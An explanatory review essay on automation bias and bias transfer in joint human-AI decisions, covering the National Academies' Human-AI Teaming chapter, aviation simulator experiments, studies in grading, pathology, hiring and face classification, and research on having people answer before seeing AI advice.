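# Reducing human and AI biases in joint human-AI decision making

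## What the National Academies report asked, and why a human check is not independent

In joint human-AI decision making, an AI system gives a recommendation, score or alert, and a person makes the final decision. A doctor may consult a diagnostic program before choosing a treatment, a pilot may get a warning with a suggested response, and a security analyst may work from a machine's summary of intelligence reports. Organisations often keep a person involved to catch the machine's mistakes, and people sometimes do catch them. But those mistakes also change what people think, and the machine learns from data that contains human mistakes.

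Chapter 8 of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) deals with this problem. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, produced the report for the 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Wing wanted to know whether existing research could support the design of AI for future operations. A committee of eleven, with backgrounds in human factors, psychology, AI and military operations, started work in May 2021 and had nine months to finish.

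The plans of the report's client, the US military, shaped the questions. The military was moving towards multi-domain operations, in which commanders coordinate action across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace at once, and it wanted AI to process the data fast enough. A user in that position has little time to check a recommendation, and the committee found that there is usually no way to tell how much confidence it deserves. The situations are often new, so the AI will sometimes face cases its training data didn't cover. The committee had in mind outcomes such as collateral damage and the killing of friendly troops.

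Much of the evidence came from four decades of research on automation, often in flight simulators. The National Academies applied those findings to AI by treating it as "a form of highly capable automation". This is a reasonable starting point, but the aids in the experiments below did not learn from their users and could not generate fluent arguments for their advice.

### Human bias, AI bias and team bias

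A human decision bias is a systematic departure of a person's judgement from a stated standard, such as accuracy or rational choice. In anchoring, people's judgements stay too close to the first value or answer they saw. In confirmation bias, people seek and favour evidence for what they already believe. In a framing effect, the wording changes the choice, as when people think better of an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% death rate. Many of these habits save effort and allow quick decisions, which is probably why people have them.

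An AI bias is a systematic error in an AI system's outputs caused by its data, labels or design. The National Academies listed three points at which people let bias into a human-AI team.

The first step is data curation, in which people choose and label the examples. If they choose examples of only one adversary's tactics, the model will do badly against another's. Some labels are also inconsistent or wrong, a problem called label noise. The committee cited an analysis of ten widely used datasets in which an average of 3.4% of the labels were wrong.

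Bias can also enter through algorithm design. The committee cited one study that identified at least ten subjective decisions by designers that could affect the quality of the result. The committee found no accepted practice for reviewing such decisions.

The last is interpretation. Many models produce probabilities, which even experts read badly. It is odd to call this AI bias, since the output may be sound. If a system outputs a 70% chance of a threat and the user treats it as a certainty, the user has made the error.

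The chapter is mainly about human-AI team bias, the committee's term for error that arises because the person's judgement depends on the AI's output. For example, someone who would have been right alone can go wrong because of the AI's advice.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It has the longest research record of any form of team bias, and it predates machine learning in the cockpit. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a display reports a fire. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when an aircraft drifts off its altitude, no alarm sounds, and the pilot does not look at the altimeter.

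The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues were documenting commission errors by 1992. In their experiment, described by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning during a simulated engine fire. 75% of them complied, compared with 25% who made the same error with a traditional checklist. In 1998 Mosier's group explained that people make such errors to save mental effort, using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Other researchers have put more weight on excessive trust in machines. Jovchevski and colleagues use both explanations to separate a weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and follow the machine anyway. Getting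 people to look at the evidence will correct only the weak form.

Omission errors are harder to attribute to automation, because people also miss things without it. A missed alarm in an automated cockpit may only reflect ordinary inattention. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) therefore compared performance on the same simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

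Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

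On the six silent events, students with the monitor missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these rates as 41% and 3%, taken from the published article. The discussion in Skitka's NASA report gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy. Students made even more errors when the monitor gave wrong instructions. They followed 3.92 of the six on average, or 65%, although their instruments showed the right answer. One student resisted all six wrong instructions, while nearly a quarter of students followed every one.

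In the 1999 study, students with the monitor responded correctly to about 89 events in 100 and students without it to about 84, because the monitor was right on 88 of the 100. The article's abstract states that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones, which is true of the events where the monitor failed but not of the whole run. An aid can raise average performance and still create a kind of error that was rare without it. Whether the gain is worth it depends on how serious those new errors are.

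Simple overtrust does not explain the result very well, because the aided students underrated the monitor. They thought it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, yet they still relied on it instead of checking for themselves. However, students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no difference between individuals and two-person crews in either omission or commission errors. An on-screen prompt to verify each instruction did not help, nor did telling people in training that they must verify. Teaching people about both kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

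Professional pilots made similar errors, not just students with nothing at stake. Aviation Today also described simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all of them shut down an engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

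### Why the errors multiply

The committee based an argument about reliability on findings like these. Engineers often protect a system by running two components in parallel, so that it fails only when both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that both occur is the product of their individual probabilities, which is very small. People who add a human reviewer to an AI system tend to reason the same way.

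A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first starts from that answer rather than judging the case independently. According to the National Academies, people often anchor on the AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system errs in 10% of cases and that a person working alone would miss 20% of those errors. If the person's check is independent of the AI's advice, 2% of all cases end wrong (0.10 × 0.20). If seeing the wrong advice raises the miss rate to 60%, 6% end wrong (0.10 × 0.60). Three times as many errors get through, even though the AI's error rate and the reviewer haven't changed.

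The 20% in this sum is an unassisted baseline, which is how often the same people miss problems without AI advice. It has to be measured on the cases the AI gets wrong, because those cases may be hard for everybody. A reviewer who misses 5% of problems overall could easily miss 20% of the ones the AI gets wrong, even without seeing its advice. An evaluator who used the 5% figure would mistake the difficulty of these cases for automation bias.

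Six per cent is still better than the 10% that would go wrong with no reviewer, so a dependent check can be worth having. It is just worth much less than the organisation thinks if it approved the system on the strength of the 2%. And the sum so far assumes that the person never overrules the AI when it is right. People do overrule it, sometimes through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct automated advice because it comes from a machine. With *e* for the AI's error rate, *m* for the share of its errors that the person misses and *r* for the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly rejects, the total is

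error rate of the pair = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

If *r* is only 5% and the other numbers stay the same, the pair errs in 6% + 4.5% = 10.5% of cases, slightly more than the AI would alone.

### The experiments behind the argument

Real miss rates have to come from experiments, and the committee relied on a handful from aviation. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), the oldest and most revealing of these, tested 30 airline pilots using software for changing course around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer filled in fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route within limits they chose for turbulence and rain. The last ten automatically got a suggested route when the program detected a problem.

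In one of the four scenarios, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program made a poor suggestion. It treated the weather forecast as certain and routed the aircraft between two severe storm cells that could grow together. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the suggestion chose that route, as did three of the ten who could request a suggestion and one of the ten who sketched their own routes.

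With only ten pilots in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of three. What the pilots did and said while choosing is better evidence. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who sketched, so the automatic group did check. Several of them plotted a western route, rejected it solely because they saw moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route. They showed no sign of having asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One pilot who did this said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues rightly thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this, because the pilots were hardly passive but had come to treat the computer's suggestion as the default, to be replaced only if another route looked better.

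The same software helped in another scenario. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose a slower route into headwinds, while 19 of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes chose the better one.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a larger effect in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, most with ice building up on the wings or tail. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that told them what to do. The information was right 70% of the time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), reporting on the wider icing project, give stall rates of 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information did the most harm when the display gave commands and when the icing was of an unfamiliar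 kind.

At those rates, a pilot using an aid that is 70% reliable would stall in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than with no aid. The aid would need to be right about 83% of the time to break even. This rough calculation assumes that the stall rates stay the same as reliability changes, but they might not, since pilots could well rely more on a better aid.

The air traffic evidence is narrower than chapter 8 suggests. The committee says that controllers performed better on their own than with an imperfect conflict-detection system. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced controllers and found that a reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid was imperfect, the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. That supports the point about wrong advice,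 but it doesn't show that imperfect aids make controllers worse in general.

In Chapter 8, the committee wrote that when AI systems are wrong, their human partners are "much more likely ..." than people with no advice. The range appears to be the difference in percentage points between advised and unadvised groups, although the chapter does not show how it was derived. Two of the studies cited for it fit this reading. In the flight-planning experiment, the share of pilots making the poor choice rose from 10% to 40%, a gap of 30 points and a fourfold increase. In the icing experiment, stalls rose from 30% to 89%, a gap of 59 points and roughly a tripling. The range does not match the relative increases or the shares of people who erred in these studies. It describes a few small simulator studies and should not go into a risk estimate for some other system.

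The chapter's next sentence adds that this effect "has also been called concept drift", which misuses the term. Concept drift normally means a change over time in the relationship that a model has learned, as when fraudsters alter their methods and last year's warning signs stop predicting fraud. The change happens in the world that the model describes and can occur without a human reviewer.

### The five research objectives

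The committee closed the chapter with five objectives, which in plain words are these:

- Objective 8-1 is to find out how people and AI systems change each other's biases when both keep learning. The committee wanted to know how the influence develops over repeated interaction and who should be accountable for it. It also raised an awkward question: how much authority should a person have to correct an AI system's bias when the person may be biased too?
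- Objective 8-2 concerns enemies. Phishing already exploits human bias, and attackers can exploit the weaknesses of algorithms in a similar way. The committee asked how to defend a team against both, and how defenders might turn an attacker's own biases against them.
- Objective 8-3 deals with small and sparse datasets, which are normal in warfare because many situations have few precedents. Methods for learning from little data existed. The committee's complaint was that nobody had addressed the biases that such systems then pass on to the team.
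- Objective 8-4 calls for models that predict a person's biases as they develop, so that the AI can adapt its responses to the individual. Cybersecurity researchers had begun to try this.
- Objective 8-5 is to detect and prevent bias before deployment, including in systems that go on learning. Existing techniques mostly explained a bias after it had emerged. The committee also wanted ways to measure bias in the team as a whole, and to learn how the biases of the people who curate data affect what the AI learns.

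These are directions for research more than testable goals, and none includes a criterion for success. They are among 57 research objectives in the full report. The US Navy found that too many to act on, so it held a workshop at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, where 23 specialists in human factors and computer science and three active-duty sailors cut the list to five priorities. The near-term priorities were measures of how well a human-AI team performs and testbeds for studying such teams. The next was better ways of sharing tasks between people and AI. The long-term priorities were AI that is aware of its human teammates and multidisciplinary groups to develop human-AI teams.

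Bias was not one of the five, but work on them could still cover some of it. A good measure of team performance would have to account for what happens when the advice is wrong, and an AI system that is aware of its teammates might come to predict their errors, much as objective 8-4 proposed.

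## How bias passes between people and AI systems

The aviation experiments compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none, so they did not show whether people follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine or would follow the same advice from a colleague just as readily. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

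### Single errors

Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were right, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. A checklist marked each answer right or wrong, so teachers could find the fair grade by counting. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had. They then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade. A teacher who kept the 5 was three points off.

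When the suggested grade was too harsh, the remaining gap averaged 1.39 points with the colleague label and 1.59 with the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the gap averaged 1.94 points with the colleague label and 1.82 with the AI label. This difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

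The AI label was only part of the problem. Even when the suggested grade carried a colleague's name, the average gap was nearly half the original error in the harsh version and nearly two-thirds in the lenient one, though the task required only counting. No group graded the same work without a suggestion, so the results can't separate anchoring on the suggested 5 from the teachers' own ideas of a fair mark.

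It is also unclear why the AI label had any effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent and responsible for its grade. But after grading, teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, including in the harsh version. It is hard to see how a belief in the AI's superior competence could explain the result if most teachers didn't hold it.

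In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI system's estimates. They had a time limit on half of the images in each round. They generally performed better with the AI, but the researchers also found an automation bias rate of 7%.

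In 38 of the 560 assessments that the experts made with AI, the expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side after wrong AI advice. Counted the same way, the advice corrected 29 errors.

The chance that an expert will accept wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right and those where the expert had already been wrong alone. But the AI may not have caused all 38 cases. An expert who looks at the same image two weeks later may give a different estimate even without advice, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

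Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent. The estimates ended up further from the truth when experts were hurried, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a descriptive comparison of a few dozen cases.

Rosbach and colleagues also examined how far the advice pulled the experts' estimates. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

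If an expert first says 30%, the AI says 50% and the expert settles on 40%, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. Using a statistical model built on the same idea, the researchers found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more under time pressure. They call this anchoring, which is debatable because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a good way to reduce error. Giving the AI about half the weight is a bias only if its estimate should count for less.

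People can also give advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions and, on average, performed no better with them. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. When a radiologist and an AI system read the same scan, an ambiguous shadow can mislead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Organisations make a similar mistake when they treat a human check as independent of the AI.

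The 7% count also leaves out experts who were wrong from the start. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), also based on 28 pathology experts, studied cases where wrong AI output agreed with a person's own error. It found signs of confirmation bias, with the AI's answer reinforcing the mistake. Time pressure appeared to weaken this effect, so hurrying people doesn't seem to worsen every kind of bias in joint human-AI decisions.

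### Bias for and against groups

A reviewer who looks at one case at a time may not notice that an AI system's errors tend to hurt the same group. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied this in hiring. They had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and analysed 1,526 screening scenarios.

Each scenario had five candidates, four of whom had similar qualifications. Two of these four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who passed over the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and only one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control the bias in them.

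Without AI, participants had an estimated 49% chance of choosing a White majority for high-status jobs and 41% for low-status jobs. With neutral recommendations, the figures were 49% and 54%, and neither differed significantly from the figure without AI. When the AI recommended only White candidates for a high-status job, the chance rose to 90%. When it recommended only candidates from the other group, participants chose a majority from that group about 91% of the time. The researchers also tested a milder bias, modelled on preferences they had measured in three real language models. Participants' choices then closely matched the AI's rates, with no significant differences.

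Biased recommendations could sway even participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant. When the AI had a severe bias that followed the usual stereotype, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status ones, these participants' choices shifted by only 4 percentage points on average. When an equally severe bias ran the other way, their choices shifted by 49 points. Perhaps they recognised and discounted the familiar bias but did not think to look for the unfamiliar one.

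Some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times in a sorting task to measure how strongly a person associates two ideas, here race and social status, before screening the résumés. They selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job up to 13% more often. This result is tentative because the overall interaction between job status and task order was significant, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was. The interaction suggests that people made less stereotyped choices after the test. It doesn't show that they became better at resisting a biased AI, because it combines all the recommendation conditions, including the one without AI. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their decisions.

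The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with quite different results. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already added up numbers, in the hiring version, or decided how much of a loan to repay, in the lending version. The professionals earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

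One group of professionals had no AI. A second had a "fair" AI system that did not use gender or nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals what each system favoured, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals relied equally little on both systems. Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by following either system every time.

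Weak reliance on the AI did not prevent discrimination. Without AI, the professionals had tended to choose women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, they came to discriminate against women and Italians. A small influence can have this effect if it works in the same direction across thousands of decisions.

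The professionals also brought their own biases to the task. Their stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair system, the generic system or no AI, so fair advice did not remove their biases, but it did not increase the influence of those biases either. In their conclusion, Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as subject to algorithm aversion and write that they overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

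The 90% in the American study and the 55% in the European one measure different things. In the résumé task, anyone who accepted both recommendations from a severely biased AI chose a majority from the favoured group, whoever the third candidate was. The four main candidates were also about equally good, so a hurried person could easily break the tie by following the AI, without choosing weaker candidates. The European applicants differed in visible ways, such as education and interview score, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing.

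The studies also prepared participants differently. Wilson and colleagues concealed the purpose of their study, while the European researchers had people state their own preferences and then described the AI's, which may have made the professionals more sceptical of both systems. Experience could matter too, since the Americans were online participants and few had hired many people. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so the explanation remains a guess. The equal qualifications seem the most important difference. If so, biased advice will affect decisions most when candidates are closely matched.

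### From people to AI and back to people

In all of these studies, the bias started in the AI's output, or the researchers put it there. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a bias from people into an AI system and then into other people.

They began with 50 people who each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and the person judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. The researchers coded each "more sad" answer as 1 and each "more happy" answer as 0, and defined bias as

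bias = (1/*n*) Σ *C*ᵢ − 0.5

where *Cᵢ* is the answer to array *i* and *n* is the number of answers. In other words, bias is the mean classification minus 0.5. People called 53% of the arrays "more sad", a bias of 0.03. Most of it came from the first block of trials, and it shrank with practice.

The researchers then used these 5,000 answers to train a neural network to classify images. They tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were again more sad, and it classified 65% as more sad. The bias had grown from 0.03 to 0.15.

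Next, 50 new people did the task alone for 150 trials and then with the network for 300. On each trial with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. The researchers were mainly interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's answer to that array. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 49.9% when people worked alone to an average of 56.3% with the network, and reached 61% in the last block.

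This differs from automation bias in a cockpit, where a pilot who follows a false fire warning may still judge the next engine correctly without the warning. These people had started to see the faces differently. Asking them to answer before seeing the AI's advice would not have given an unbiased check, because their answers would already have reflected what they had learned from the AI on earlier trials.

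### Why noisy labels make the bias grow

Glickman and Sharot trained the network again on different sets of labels to find out why its bias was so much larger than the people's. The table shows their results, with bias measured as how many percentage points the share of "more sad" answers was above 50%.

| Labels used for training | Correct labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network's answers |
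|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True answers with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight tilt to "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last three sets had the same bias and differed only in label noise. When nearly all the labels were correct, the network learned to predict them from the faces. When the labels were random, the faces gave no information about them, and the only useful pattern left was that "more sad" was slightly more common. Guessing at random matches 50% of such labels, while always answering "more sad" matches 53%. Training favors the more accurate strategy, so a bias of three percentage points in the labels led the network to answer "more sad" every time.

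The participants' labels were between these extremes. They were right 63% of the time, so the network could learn something from the faces, but the more common answer was still the better guess when an array was hard to read. The bias grows partly because the network has to give a yes-or-no answer. A system that reported a 53% chance of "more sad" for an unreadable array would pass on the bias without enlarging it.

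The 3.4% average label error that the National Academies cited is close to the rate in the second row of the table. If errors are that rare, this kind of amplification may be small. The third row is probably a better guide to data in which people made quick judgements on unclear cases, such as whether a blurred object is a threat.

The committee's objective 8-3 concerned small and sparse datasets. The experiment did not vary the amount of data, so anything it implies about such datasets is an inference. With few examples, a model is less likely to find the real pattern in noisy data. Small samples are also more likely to be uneven by chance. If 50 labels come from cases that are truly half and half, a split of 27 to 23 or worse will occur about two-thirds of the time. With 5,000 labels, a split as uneven as 53% to 47% would almost never happen by chance. A model trained on a few noisy records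 could therefore amplify a bias that no person had. Clean labels should reduce this risk even when there are few of them.

### Would people do the same to each other?

Glickman and Sharot repeated the sequence with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays, calling 54.8% of them "more sad", which was not significantly different from the first group's 53%. A third group worked with the second group's answers. They changed their minds in only 11% of disagreements and did not become measurably more biased.

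In that comparison, the human answers were less biased than the network's, and people also knew that they came from humans. To separate these effects, the researchers switched the labels in two further groups. People who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person answered "more sad" 50.5% of the time in the first block and 55.3% in the last. For people who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI, the figure rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. So both the content of the advice and its supposed source mattered. The supposed source especially affected whether people changed their minds, which fits the Greek teachers' greater tolerance of a harsh grade from an AI.

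People also learned from good advice. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of moving dots was going to the right before they saw a program's answer. After they worked with a program that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. After they worked with a program that overestimated by about 25 points, their average bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small part of the program's bias. They believed that the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two programs' measured influence was about equal.

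The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

Other experiments support the idea that people acquire biases from AI systems. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that was wrong about one mixture. They made more errors on that mixture than unassisted people did, and almost no errors on the others. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) found that people learned bias from an AI in the same way,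 and that a warning reduced this effect. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice also tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so a user survey would be a poor way to detect the bias.

The evidence that bias passes back from people to AI is weaker. Glickman and Sharot showed one pass around the loop, but not the repeated growth they call a snowball effect, because they did not train a new network on the answers of people the first one had biased. They also did not measure how long the bias lasted. In practice, people may find out that a judgement was wrong and correct themselves, which could stop the growth.

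People can learn from a bad outcome only if they know which advice caused it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded aircraft in a naval battle game, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. The score depended on a series of decisions. Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and revised decisions that had little to do with the failure.

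## Changing how people review AI advice

Because people often can't tell afterwards which advice misled them, many researchers have tried to prevent errors during the review. They change when the advice appears, how much work a correction takes, what the screen shows or who reviews the advice, but leave the AI system as it is.

### What the pair has to beat

Whether a measure works depends on what the joint decisions are compared with. A strict requirement is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. A weaker one is that they do no worse than the same people without advice. The weaker requirement makes sense where legal or safety reasons prevent leaving the decision to the AI. An organisation that could let the AI decide needs to meet the strict requirement to justify having a reviewer.

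People with access to an AI model can still perform much worse than the model does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which fifty physicians worked through complex case descriptions, some with access to GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

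The strict requirement also gets harder to meet as AI improves. With *e* for the AI's error rate, *m* for the share of its errors missed and *r* for the share of its correct answers rejected, as before, the pair beats the AI alone only if

(1 − *e*) × *r* < *e* × (1 − *m*)

To improve on the AI's accuracy, the reviewer must correct more answers than they spoil. If the AI errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 40% of those errors, the reviewer can reject about 4.4% of the correct answers before accuracy falls below the AI's own. If the AI errs in only 2% of cases, that limit drops to 0.8%.

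Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, pairs beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, pairs fell short of it by 0.54.

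One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but they did not test it. All these experiments are at least three years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so cases where the AI does better alone are probably more common today.

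The unassisted baseline can also change. Sánchez also reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of cases in the three months before their centres introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if the endoscopists did get worse, a human-AI pair could pass the weaker test partly for that reason.

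### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing the task so that people have to think before they can use the AI's advice. The most direct way is to ask for their own answer first. They can then compare the AI's answer with theirs, and should be less likely to anchor on it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported an early success in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed the answers of 199 online participants who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

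When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion and explanation right away picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those given cognitive forcing. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so cognitive forcing reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice.

Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the other questions was about 67% with forcing and 72% without. Forcing helped participants catch more bad advice, but this rough calculation suggests that it also led them to use less of the good advice.

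The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is what matters. People also tended to do worse on the wrong suggestions when they liked and trusted the system more. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others, but only when the researchers counted the replacement as well as the ingredient. On the ingredient alone, both groups gained about equally.

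Later studies of answer order gave mixed results. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one, people who saw the AI's judgement first were more likely to accept it when it was wrong. In another, on medical diagnosis, showing the AI's answer first improved accuracy but also made wrong advice more influential, while doctors who answered first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes.

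People also seem to anchor less on the AI when they have longer to decide, as two of the reviewed studies found. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 people on a simulated drone search. When the AI misled them, they were right 50.2% of the time if its cue came instantly and 61.1% if it came late. The slower AI was also more accurate, so the delay may not explain the difference.

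### When answering first did not help

The most serious challenge to cognitive forcing comes from Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors.

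The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

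Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, when the AI was good, the pairs did worse than the AI and so missed the strict standard. In the other three, when the AI was bad, they did better than the AI but missed the weaker standard, because they were less accurate than the initial answers of participants who answered before seeing its advice.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall. In the last block, contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants who answered first got 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The gap between the groups changed across blocks by a statistically significant amount, but the gap in the last block would probably not be significant by itself, given how much individuals varied. The study is stronger evidence that answering first failed to help than that it does harm.

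Schlicker and colleagues tentatively attribute the failure to participants losing confidence in their first answers, even though those answers didn't get significantly worse over the experiment. Participants' confidence in their own answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Having heard that the system was 96% accurate, they seem to have doubted themselves when it disagreed with them.

Deferring to the AI was sensible as long as it was right 96% of the time. If a doctor who is right 75% of the time disagrees with such an AI, and their errors are independent, the AI is eight times as likely as the doctor to be right (0.96 × 0.25 against 0.04 × 0.75). The participants' mistake was failing to notice that the AI's accuracy had fallen. Only 12.5% reported the decline unprompted, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Such a decline is hard to see when reviewing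 one case at a time, which is a reason for organisations to monitor the system's results as well.

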